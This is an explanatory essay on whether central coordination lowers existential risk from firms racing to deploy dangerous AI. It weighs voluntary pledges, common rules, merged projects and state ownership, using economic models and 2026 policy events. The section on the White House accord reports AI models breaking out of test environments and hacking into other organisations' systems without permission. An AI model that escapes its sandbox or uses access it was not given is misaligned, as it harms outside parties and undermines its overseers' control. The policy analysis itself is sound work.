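# Does central coordination reduce existential risk from firms racing to deploy unsafe technology?

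## The question and the terms it needs

Some technologies could endanger everyone, including people who have no part in making them. Central coordination means that one authority decides whether, and how fast, all the developers under it may proceed. Economists, philosophers and policy writers disagree about whether this would make a catastrophe less likely. They now argue mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), but most of the historical evidence comes from nuclear and biological technology, which governments have developed in their own programmes.

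Suppose several firms are developing the same product, which could do enormous harm if it goes wrong. Each firm would like another year to test it, but a firm that waits may lose the market to one that does not, so somebody releases early and the harm follows. Supporters of central coordination argue that a single careful authority with power over all the firms might have held the product back. Critics reply that this authority would in practice be a state, and states have rivals too. A government that makes its own firms wait may find that a foreign government has let its firms carry on, and no higher authority can hold both to the same schedule.

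In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several rival American companies soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount this episode in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and write that the obstacle is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. They add that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect the incumbent firms. They model competition between firms, but they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

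### Four terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This definition follows Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom counts as existential catastrophes some futures in which people survive but can never improve their condition. He warns that global coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world's population would, without adequate safeguards, create existential risks of its own, for instance under a repressive totalitarian regime. So an authority could remove a danger of extinction without lowering existential risk overall.

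Nobody can calculate the size of existential risk from past cases, so the figures here rest on judgement. Bostrom called estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century fairly typical. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of one in six.

An externality is a cost or benefit to others that the person causing it neither pays for nor is paid for. A household that burns its rubbish in the garden saves the collection fee, and the neighbours breathe the smoke. With a dangerous technology, the externality is the risk of harm. A developer who hurries keeps the profit from being early, while most of the people who would suffer if something went wrong have no share in the firm.

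A public good is something everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it. A street lamp, for example, lights the street for everyone, including residents who refused to help pay for it.

A race is a competition in which the first to finish wins a prize and taking care slows competitors down. Two newspapers chasing the same story are in a race, because the editor who stops to check the facts may publish second. A race can continue even when everyone in it wants it to end. In the model of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk of disaster relative to their profits would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. Nations can race too. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use "AI race" for the pressure that pushes both corporations and nations to deploy unsafe systems.

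### Survival as a public good

Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk is a global public good. A safeguard that makes extinction less likely benefits everyone, and the party that pays for it cannot withhold the benefit from those who paid nothing. The payer therefore captures only a small part of the value it creates, and economic theory predicts that markets will supply too little of such goods. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to large nations, and adds that even a world state might capture only the benefits to people now alive, when most of those who stand to gain from humanity's survival do not exist yet. Future people would pay enormous sums for a slightly safer present if they could, but as Leigh observed in the lecture for the Australian Treasury, they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue.

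A state can ignore some of the harm it does to others, which weakens the argument that it should take over because firms ignore such harm. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so an American government that gave full weight to its own citizens and none to foreigners would count roughly one death in twenty-five. That is far more than a company counts on behalf of its shareholders, but still a small fraction of the total.

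But a party that bears only part of a harm may still bear enough to be careful. The Australian Treasury lecture reports calculations by the economist Charles Jones of how much a society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI if it places no value on future generations. Some versions give 1 per cent of national income a year, and the baseline "selfish" version gives more than 8 per cent. If those figures are roughly right, self-interest alone gives a government strong reason for caution. Something similar can be true of firms. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm counts only the end of its own profits as a loss, but when the danger is great enough, restraint is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it.

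The number of parties that must take part depends on the danger. In Bostrom's example, any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole planet. Giving up a dangerous line of research may require every state to join, because a single defector could cancel the benefit. Most of the dispute about central coordination concerns this kind of restraint, which may fail unless everyone takes part.

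### Degrees of central coordination

Proposals range from centralising very little to centralising nearly everything. The weakest arrangement is a voluntary pledge, which is only loosely coordination because developers promise restraint but no authority can hold them to it. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia recently signed one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It asks each company for internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Basu (2026) described the terms in the Axios report *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the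 accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed.

A pledge that did cover speed would also have problems. In Gan's model of three competing laboratories, each would gain by breaking an agreement to slow down. If one laboratory alone kept to the agreed pace, risk would fall only 27 per cent as much as it would if all three did. The inputs are illustrative, so the exact percentage should be given little weight. The pessimistic result also depends on the assumption that each laboratory chooses one level of research effort and keeps to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment, and mutual restraint can hold without a government if the risk is high enough. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, so the strength of a pledge may depend a good deal on what rivals can see.

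A common rule is a binding limit that applies to every developer and leaves them separate. It might cap the share of computing power that each laboratory uses for research, which is the form Gan studies. A single project merges the developers within a country or bloc into one organisation that does all the frontier work, meaning work on the most advanced systems. Under state ownership of one industry, a government body replaces private firms as the developer, and the rest of the economy stays the same. In a planned economy, officials decide what every industry produces, and no firm competes for profit. Some critics of capitalism want to move at least some way in this direction, partly because of existential risk. A worldwide authority would have power over developers in every country, including state-owned developers.

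These do not fall in a strict order. A private monopoly would be a single project without state ownership, and a state could own several laboratories that compete for its budget. A worldwide authority differs from the rest more in how widely it applies than in how much it controls. It might enforce no more than a common rule, provided it had some means of verification, or checking that each party keeps the agreement.

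### What centralising can change

Central coordination can change the number of rivals, the motive of whoever decides on deployment, and the share of the harm that the decision-maker bears. It may change only some of these, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them as a single change.

The contest motive is the part of a developer's reason to hurry that comes from winning the prize from rivals. Gan measures the pressure to hurry by how large a reduction in danger a laboratory would require before it accepted one more month of delay. When the model holds the industry's total danger at a given pace constant regardless of the number of laboratories, the required reduction roughly doubles as that number goes from two to four. If each new laboratory instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, laboratories may each race less hard as their number grows, although total risk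 still rises in the cases Gan computed. The number of firms is an imperfect guide to the contest motive, because a common rule that makes all firms arrive together leaves just as many rivals but stops any of them from winning the prize by being faster.

Who makes the decision is a separate matter from the motive behind it. If the laboratories formed a cartel and set a single pace to maximise their joint profit, the decision would be central but the motive would still be profit. State ownership replaces profit with whatever the responsible officials want, which could be public safety, re-election or a military advantage over another country. Whether that change helps is an empirical question about officials, and arguments about the failings of markets cannot settle it.

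Each of the three laboratories in Gan's model counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two would also lose their stakes in a catastrophe. The part it leaves out is called the hazard externality. A cartel would count the losses of all three laboratories, but not those of anyone outside the industry. A national government would also count its citizens' losses, and a worldwide authority could count those of everyone now living, but it would count people not yet born only as far as the living chose to care about them.

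| Arrangement | Rivals at home | Motive behind the pace | Losses the decider bears, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | As many as before | Profit | Those of each firm's owners |
| Common rule set by a government | As many as before, under one limit | Government aims for the limit, profit within it | Those of the country's citizens |
| Single project | None | The owner's aims | Those of the owner, private or public |
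| State ownership of one industry | None, or several state bodies | Government aims | Those of the country's citizens |
| Planned economy | None that compete for profit | Government aims | Those of the country's citizens |
| Worldwide authority | Depends on its rules, which also bind foreign rivals | Aims of the states or officials who run it | Those of everyone now alive |

Only a worldwide authority acts directly on rivals abroad. The other arrangements can end a race within a country but still leave that country in a race with other countries.

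People who agree that AI development should be "centralised" often have different rows of this table in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI together, as remedies for a single problem. Regulation can leave firms privately owned and seeking profit. Public control changes the owner and perhaps the motive, but does not by itself restrain a foreign competitor. International coordination addresses foreign competition but may leave ownership unchanged. Evidence for one of these remedies is often not evidence for another. A model of racing firms can be used to study what happens when the number of rivals falls, but not whether officials take more care than managers. The safety record of state-run programmes is relevant to how careful officials are, but hardly at all to whether a foreign government would slow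 down in response.

Participants in this debate fall into roughly four camps. The first holds that firms competing for profit will deploy dangerous technology because most of the harm falls on others, so a national authority should control its development. The second objects that states also race one another, so national control moves the competition from firms to states and may make it worse. The third accepts this objection and concludes that only coordination among all the leading states, or an authority above them, would lower the risk. The fourth fears power concentration, in which a small group gains control over others that no remaining body can check, and holds that central control could itself be an existential catastrophe.

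## The case that profit-seeking firms will deploy dangerous technology

In *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, the philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh (2025) argues that private firms might endanger everyone without wishing to. He defines capitalism as a structure in which private owners, or managers acting for them, make most decisions about production under the pressure of market competition. In his view, these owners do not pay for most of the harm they do to strangers and future people, they care too little about the far future, and competition punishes any owner who tries to do better. He concludes that concern for the long-term future is a reason to make economies less capitalist, for instance by putting the most dangerous industries under state control. He is less sure that it is a reason to replace capitalism altogether, and he admits that he has not proved even the milder conclusion.

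### Harm that nobody charges for

Venkatesh treats harm to strangers and future people as an externality. Customers and suppliers influence a firm's decisions through the prices they will pay or accept, but people outside the transaction have no such influence, and those not yet born also cannot complain.

Venkatesh then imagines that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has invented something that would greatly reduce the chance of human extinction. A profit-maximising Alphabet would deploy the invention only if doing so cost less than its own shareholders would pay for a better chance of survival. Survival is a public good, so Alphabet could not collect from the billions of other people who would benefit. He next imagines a product, perhaps a kind of AI, that is slightly useful and makes extinction significantly more likely. Alphabet could still profit by releasing it, because most of the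 victims would be people with no stake in the company. The public would not pay Alphabet enough to keep the product off the market, because its absence would also be a public good.

People can often resolve smaller externalities by bargaining. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who otherwise favours free markets, a noisy bakery settles with its few neighbours by giving them free bread. A bakery that pollutes a whole city cannot negotiate with every resident, but a government can regulate it, and governments in rich countries have cleaned up the air in most of their cities. A danger to the whole world has too many potential victims for bargaining, and no single government has power over everyone who might cause it.

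A chief executive who thought that a product would probably kill everyone would gain nothing by selling it, because the firm's owners and managers would die too. This deterrent is weaker when the risk is small. Suppose that a product adds one chance in 10,000 of human extinction, and that each person would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. A firm's 100,000 shareholders would then count the risk to themselves as a loss of $100 million, while the loss to the world's 8 billion people would be $8 trillion. Any expected profit between those two figures makes the launch attractive to the shareholders, even though the profit is smaller than the loss to people now alive. These numbers are invented, and the gap would be narrower because many people could not afford $1,000. It would still be enormous, because a firm's shareholders are such a small part of humanity.

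### How steeply firms discount the future

A discount rate is the percentage by which someone values a benefit less for each year it is delayed. Venkatesh argues that investors base theirs on the interest they could earn elsewhere. He uses 1.7 per cent a year, the average return after inflation on long-term American government debt over 30 years. At that rate, $20 grows to 20 × 1.017¹⁰⁰, or about $108, in a century, so an investor would rather have $20 now than $100 in a century. Over a thousand years, the $20 grows to about $419 million.

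Venkatesh uses the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change for comparison. Stern discounted future people's welfare only to account for the chance that society would end, which he put at 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent a century.

| Future benefit | Worth today at 1.7 per cent | Worth today at 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 in 100 years | $18.53 | $90.49 |
| $400 million in 1,000 years | About $19 | About $147 million |

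Venkatesh thinks investors will always have reason to discount the future more than society should. Capital markets would collapse if civilisation did, but they could also end while society survived, through a revolution or a peaceful decision to organise the economy differently. Investors therefore run a greater risk than society does of never collecting a distant reward. Managers have further reasons to be impatient, since their firm may fail or they may retire before a long project pays off.

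The two rates measure slightly different things. *Comparing Time Present with Time Future*, an article on Stern's review, gives the discount rate for money as r = δ + ηg, plus a third term omitted here. δ is pure time preference, a preference for having benefits sooner. ηg accounts for economic growth, because an extra dollar will do people less good if they are richer. Stern's 0.1 per cent is δ alone. If incomes grow by 1.5 per cent a year and η is 1, his method gives a rate of 1.6 per cent for money, almost the same as the investor's. For an ordinary investment such as a railway, the supposed short-sightedness of markets nearly disappears. Lives are different, because a person's survival does not matter less when that person is richer. Venkatesh says that he uses dollars only for illustration and is concerned with welfare, so his argument suits extinction better than most other long-term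 problems.

Some economists also reject Stern's 0.1 per cent. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, object that Stern ignored agent-relative ethics, on which people may reasonably care more about those close to them than about strangers. They think most people worldwide probably see future generations this way. If they are right, a government that followed its citizens' values would also discount the distant future more than Stern did, and the gap between firms' discount rates and society's would be smaller.

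Another defence of firms is that owners can sell what they own. Tabarrok (2024), in the discussion under *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, gives the example of a farmer about to retire, who still gains from looking after the soil because exhausting it in the last season would lower the price of the farm. A politician about to leave office has no such incentive. The philosopher John Broome, whom Venkatesh quotes, applies similar reasoning to a forester choosing between oaks and redwoods that nobody will fell for centuries. The forester thinks about what a buyer will pay, the buyer thinks about the next buyer, and so on until the last owner sells timber to people not yet born.

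Venkatesh replies that this chain of sales can break. Suppose someone has good reason to believe that people in ten thousand years will prefer cherry trees. Planting them now pays only if every later owner can sell the land, and before then a state might seize the forest or people might abolish money. The planter must be less confident that markets will still connect him with future people than he is about what those people will want.

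The farm is also a poor guide to existential risk, whatever the length of the chain, because a farmer can fence off good soil and charge the next owner for it, but nobody can withhold humanity's survival from people who don't pay. If investors thought a product might end the world, the company's share price would fall only enough to reflect the profits they themselves might lose.

Companies can outlive their owners, which might make them more patient. Schwartz (2012) notes that corporations can legally exist forever, and argues that they should invest as an immortal person would, with a long horizon and a low discount rate. Stout (2015), in *The Corporation as Time Machine*, argues that board-controlled companies can carry wealth forward to later generations, but believes that the modern insistence that companies pursue only shareholder value is damaging this ability. Even an immortal company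 would be planning only for its own long-term profits, and could still ignore harm to others.

If firms already ignore harm to strangers, discounting cannot make them give that harm any less weight, so it adds less to the argument than it may seem to. But it does affect how much a firm thinks it would lose in a catastrophe. A company that expected to earn $1 billion a year for ever would value that income at about $59 billion at a discount rate of 1.7 per cent, and at $1 trillion at 0.1 per cent. Owners who discount more steeply therefore have less to lose from a catastrophe, even one that could happen next year. Discounting would also weaken a government's attempt to solve the problem by promising firms a reward in the distant future.

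### What happens to a firm that holds back

Some people who own or run firms care about more than profit, and many who build AI are worried about it. Venkatesh cites a survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. If such people made the decisions, they might hold back a dangerous product even when releasing it would be profitable.

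Venkatesh returns to Alphabet to explain why this might not work. In his example, the company is now run by altruists who care about the far future and are inclined not to release the product that could cause extinction. Shareholders want a return on their investment, but Alphabet fails to make one and struggles to raise more capital, which goes instead to less scrupulous firms. The company fires its chief executive. The successor is also moral and cares a great deal about the long term, but she sees that Alphabet will keep declining unless it releases the product, and that a less scrupulous competitor would then take its place and probably release something just as dangerous. She releases the product because refusing may lose her the job without making anyone safer.

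Venkatesh's longest real example is Citigroup before the financial crisis of 2007–8. Its chief executive, Chuck Prince, had kept the bank out of the boom in securities backed by American mortgages. Citigroup's profits and share price fell behind those of its rivals, and Prince came under growing pressure. From 2005 he authorised a rapid expansion into the business despite his reservations. He said in 2007 that as long as the music was playing, "you got to get up and dance." Venkatesh considers Google's own history an even closer match to his story about Alphabet. He cites the writer Shoshana Zuboff, who claims that Google adopted a business model based on harvesting data because it needed investment after the dot-com bubble burst. He sees a similar pressure in OpenAI's move from non-profit to for-profit status in search of capital. These cases make the Alphabet story believable, but they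 were chosen because the firms gave way to pressure, so they don't show how often firms do.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, describes a milder form of the same pressure, in which a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Losing some market share is much less extreme than being replaced, which the Alphabet story requires. The story assumes that the company depends on outside investors, but a firm with large profits from other products could pay for its own research for years. It also assumes that investors can remove the chief executive, which they cannot do if the founders have kept most of the votes and support her. Above all, it assumes that a rival is close behind. If the nearest rival were three years behind, the successor could spend a year on testing without losing the lead.

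*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* makes a similar argument about employees. Someone who refuses to work on more capable AI achieves little, because the firm hires a replacement who is nearly as good. A reader objected that a chief executive is in a different position because she controls how the whole company spends its money. The reader asked why she would keep spending it on more capable systems if she values her own survival and thinks the danger is near.

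Her answer may depend on how much danger she expects from other firms regardless of what she does. Suppose that rivals' products already carry a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that hers would raise it to 5.5 per cent. Her decision affects only the extra half-point, and accepting it may save the company. If ten firms reason this way, together they add 5 points, an increase that perhaps none of them would have accepted in a single decision. Firms that can watch one another may still hold back together, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the danger is great enough.

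Venkatesh also doubts that altruistic owners are as reliable as they claim to be. His examples are Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud. He calls them the two most prominent capitalists to embrace longtermism, the view that the best way to help others is to improve the very long-term future, and accuses both of putting their business interests first. Two people are a small sample, and powerful people outside business also fail to live up to their principles. The argument from competition is better because it would apply even to sincere owners.

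### Competing to be safer

Competition can also encourage care, because customers avoid products that injure or embarrass them and courts can make firms pay damages. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this in a model with one AI provider and several competing businesses that pay to use its language model. In the paper's example, the businesses are travel agencies that use the language model to run chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, not the provider, loses reputation or pays a fine.

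The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give the model. It then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can add safety training of its own, which improves only its own chatbot, and finally the agencies decide how much to sell. An agency's cost for each unit it sells, before the fee, is

c = a + b / N^β

where N is the effective amount of safety training behind its chatbot, from the provider and the agency together. The cost would fall to a if training were perfect. The size of b sets how much imperfect training costs the agency, and β sets how quickly more training reduces that cost.

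An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it earns more on each sale and can also take customers from other agencies. Its rivals lose those customers, so the switch itself adds nothing to the industry's joint profit. Competing agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise that profit. For example, with four agencies whose services are halfway along Tsoy's scale of similarity and β set at 1, a small cut in costs is worth twice as much to the agency that makes it as to the industry. If the provider does little training, the agencies raise total training to about 41 per cent above the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

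The provider's incentives are different because its training makes every agency's chatbot safer, so it has more reason to spend on safety as the number of agencies grows. But it has to bargain for its fees and collects only part of the benefit, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry. More competition among the agencies reduces their profits and can make safety less worth paying for, so total safety training may fall when another agency enters a small market.

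Legal liability has mixed effects in the model. If a regulator moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety spending stays the same. New liability encourages safety spending when training can prevent most accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable. When training can prevent only a few accidents, the loss of profit can outweigh the incentive and reduce safety spending.

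Tsoy considers lesser failures, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. In the main version of the model, harm to consumers matters only if it costs the travel agencies money, although an appendix adds it to the measure of welfare. Nobody in the model can gain by releasing a product sooner, so there is no race. The competition that encourages safety is between the travel agencies. When Tsoy adds rival AI providers, their fees fall but spending on safety stays the same. The model therefore gives no reason to expect rivalry between AI developers to make their systems safer.

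Judging by the model, competition works best against harm that also hurts the firm. Customers will pay for a chatbot that does not embarrass them, but they have much less reason to pay for one that is safer for strangers. In the bakery example, people who would all prefer a quieter town still buy the cheaper bread, because one purchase makes almost no difference to the noise. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms also have less incentive to prevent harms that are delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace. Some of the gravest dangers from AI could be all three. Liability is limited too, because a court cannot collect more than a company owns and could not collect anything after human extinction.

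Some commercial safety work may still reduce catastrophic risk. Training that stops a chatbot from helping with fraud might also make it less likely to help with a weapon. How much this helps depends on how closely the dangerous failures resemble the ones customers complain about, and Tsoy's model does not cover that.

### How much too much

Firms also ignore some of the good they do. If AI leads to a new medicine, many patients will value it at far more than the developer earns from it. A firm that received 1 per cent of the total gains and bore 1 per cent of the total losses would make the same choice as someone who weighed everyone's gains and losses. So ignoring most of the harm does not by itself show that firms take too much risk. Whether they do depends on whether their share of the gains is larger than their share of the losses.

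When the risk is extinction, a firm's shareholders very probably stand to receive a larger share of the benefits than of the harm. The 100,000 shareholders in the earlier example are one in 80,000 of the world's people, and a successful firm would surely keep more than one part in 80,000 of the value it created. Most of the benefits would also survive a year's delay, whereas extinction is permanent. But delay does harm too, because some people would die before a medicine arrived. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, or who gives no weight to future generations, could accept most of what Venkatesh says about firms and still think they are moving at about the right speed.

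If his argument is sound, profit-seeking firms tend to take more risk than they would if they bore all the consequences, but he does not estimate how much more. The extra risk might be slight where customers would notice the danger and rivals are years behind. It could be very large where almost all the harm would fall on outsiders and a cautious firm would be overtaken by a rival.

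## The case for putting development under one national authority

If firms take too much risk because rivals are close behind and strangers bear most of the harm, a national authority might reduce both problems. Suppose another year of testing would halve the danger of a new AI system. If one firm did the testing and a competitor two months behind did not, the competitor would have the market to itself for ten months. An authority with power over both firms could make both wait, and the country would lose only a year of the system's benefits.

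The authority would also count more of the harm than a firm would. In the earlier example of a product that adds one chance in 10,000 of human extinction, the firm's shareholders counted a loss of $100 million. At the same $1,000 a person, a government acting only for 340 million Americans would count $340 billion. It would also count its citizens' gains, so it would not refuse every risky product. It would allow this one if it were worth $500 billion to Americans, but not if it were worth $50 billion. The firm would release it in either case if it expected a profit of more than $100 million.

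A public agency has no shareholders to satisfy. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its first public share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would put off its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. A tax-funded agency does not depend on investors, and Venkatesh notes that states already fund research whose returns come too late for them. But the legislators who vote on the agency's budget may also want quick results.

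Central control might also reduce risk by leaving fewer laboratories that could cause a catastrophe. If four laboratories each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing one, the total risk is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent. A single laboratory with the same 2 per cent chance would pose about a quarter of that risk. The reduction is smaller if the dangers have a common cause. Laboratories that train similar models by similar methods may all turn out safe or all turn out dangerous, and in that extreme case the total risk is 2 per cent however many there are. A merged laboratory might also be more dangerous than any of the four, since it would have all their chips and staff and could build something more powerful.

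Letting each firm decide for itself also makes it more likely that one of them will release a dangerous product by mistake. Suppose five firms have each developed the same dangerous product, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A single authority that judged no better than the firms would have only a 10 per cent chance of approving it. A regulator whose approval every firm needed would have the same effect without owning the firms. But one mistaken official could also keep a harmless and useful product from everybody.

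### What governments want

All this assumes that officials would use their position to be careful. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues that they have more reason than firms to be careful with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A firm that replaces its workers with AGI cuts its costs and raises its profits. A government would gain economic growth and perhaps military advantage, but it also cares about its standing abroad and about stability and popular support, both of which AGI could damage. Lovely thinks this helps explain why firms are pursuing AGI far more aggressively than governments are. He also expects governments to be more willing to pay to reduce the risk, whereas firms would pass the cost on to everyone else.

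A participant in the same online discussion gave another reason to expect planners to go slower. A planned economy could in theory spend a fifth of its national income on computers for AI, but the officials who decided to do so would gain little more from it than other citizens, whereas a company's owners keep the returns on the computers they buy. The participant mostly saw this as a point in favour of markets, but someone who wants slower AI could use the same reasoning to argue against markets.

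Lovely describes existing governments and firms, and makes few claims about how a different economic system would behave. He mentions that the philosopher David Chalmers told him socialist societies would also face strong pressure to build AGI. His list of aims also does not show how any particular government will rank them. In September 2026 several heads of American AI companies wanted to slow down. Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology, and Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A national project under Trump might have gone faster than some of the companies' leaders wanted.

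Venkatesh makes a more modest claim, which concerns democracies. He accepts that voters can be as selfish and short-sighted as shareholders, but argues that some vote partly for the sake of others. A politician can respond to those voters without going out of business, as a firm may if it puts conscience before profit. He admits that history gives good reason to distrust anyone who claims to speak for society. His argument therefore favours a government that voters can remove, and it would be much weaker if the authority escaped their control.

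### A pledge without penalties

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves every decision with the companies that signed it. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because Trump prefers that name and ordered federal agencies to use it. He signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

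The internal controls that the companies promised are meant to monitor their models during training and deployment, cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. That last promise followed a series of incidents. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and says Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. The internal team and the outside auditor report to a board committee, which is meant to make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

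The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord also does not limit the speed of development, so a company whose controls passed an audit could still train its next model as fast as it liked. Although the board committee is independent of the managers, the board still serves the shareholders.

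Better information helps only if someone acts on it. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. They might have dismissed warnings from a second internal team too. An outside auditor is harder to ignore, though less so when its findings go only to the board.

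The accord might matter more as preparation for a law. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering this. A law that requires audits is easier to write when the companies already have auditors and have agreed on what to test. But a pledge can make a law look unnecessary. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

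### A rule for every developer

In November, Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require the leading laboratories to carry out risk assessments and accept outside testing. The law would also put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

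A waiting period of this kind would reduce the pressure from rivals without removing it. A firm that waits 90 days loses no ground if its competitor must wait 90 days too. But two firms that start the wait a month apart also finish it a month apart, so each still gains by starting first. A rule that held the leader back until the others caught up would take away that gain, but also much of the reward for inventing anything.

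By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had made three major proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy news site Transformer, describes them. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

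Requiring approval before release would catch the overconfident firm's mistake in the earlier example, provided the regulator did not make it too. It would do less about dangers that arise before release. Anthropic's four incidents all began in test environments, and a thief can copy an unreleased model. A government needs some power over training and testing to deal with those dangers, so the evaluators inside the companies may matter more than the final approval.

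The American government has already forced a company it does not own to withdraw products. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls the result a licensing system in practice.

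These interventions had real force, but they did not set a common rule. An order against one company gives its competitors a chance to gain on it, which can intensify the race. Companies that cannot predict what will prompt the next order also have little idea which precautions would help them avoid it. A published limit that applied to every company would avoid both problems.

Firms under a common rule still want profit, so they will look for whatever the rule does not cover. A cap on computing power, for example, gives them more reason to find training methods that need less of it. The regulator then has to notice the change and revise the cap, probably with fewer experts than the firms employ.

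### Merging the developers

A single project would leave no separate firms that could evade the authority's rules. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that merging Western AGI developers would reduce racing between them. The reduction might be modest, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could also restrain separate firms.

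Merging developers into one project would also end some useful rivalry. Competing developers have reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible than their rivals. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Forethought is unsure whether these benefits outweigh the pressure to cut corners. It argues that supporters of a single project should compare it with several well-regulated firms rather than unregulated ones, which makes its advantage look much smaller.

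A merger also would not necessarily slow development. The project could combine all the companies' computing power to train larger models sooner. Bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas might slow it down, and Forethought cannot say which effect would be larger. The project's owners would have one less reason to hurry, but they might still want the profits or prestige early, so someone might have to instruct the project to wait.

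The argument for merging is stronger on theft. A trained model is a large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model, perhaps with its safeguards removed. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably government protection. But a very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect, and might attract more serious attacks before its defences were ready. The government could also demand strong security from separate firms without merging them. Forethought thinks merging would probably leave fewer groups able to steal the weights, but is less sure it would stop a determined and well-funded state.

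Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Someone less worried about that could accept most of its analysis and still favour a merger, mainly to improve security.

### State ownership

If private investors owned the single project, they would still decide how much danger to accept. Venkatesh suggests that states could instead take over the industries most likely to cause a catastrophe, and names arms, biotechnology, the nuclear sector and AI. In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman also called for nationalisation.

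Venkatesh would also consider owners other than the state, as long as they were not capitalists. The choice of owner matters a good deal for the race. A laboratory owned by its workers would have no outside shareholders, but if it sold its models in a market, it would still have rivals, and its workers could lose their jobs if it fell behind. Public ownership of the whole industry could remove domestic rivals as well as outside shareholders.

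Venkatesh cites education and roads to show that public bodies can succeed where markets fail. He also mentions NASA's search for dangerous asteroids, which is closer to the problem of existential risk. In all three cases the state supplies something useful that private firms would undersupply. Holding back a profitable but dangerous product is a different task, and a government may be bad at it even if it builds good roads.

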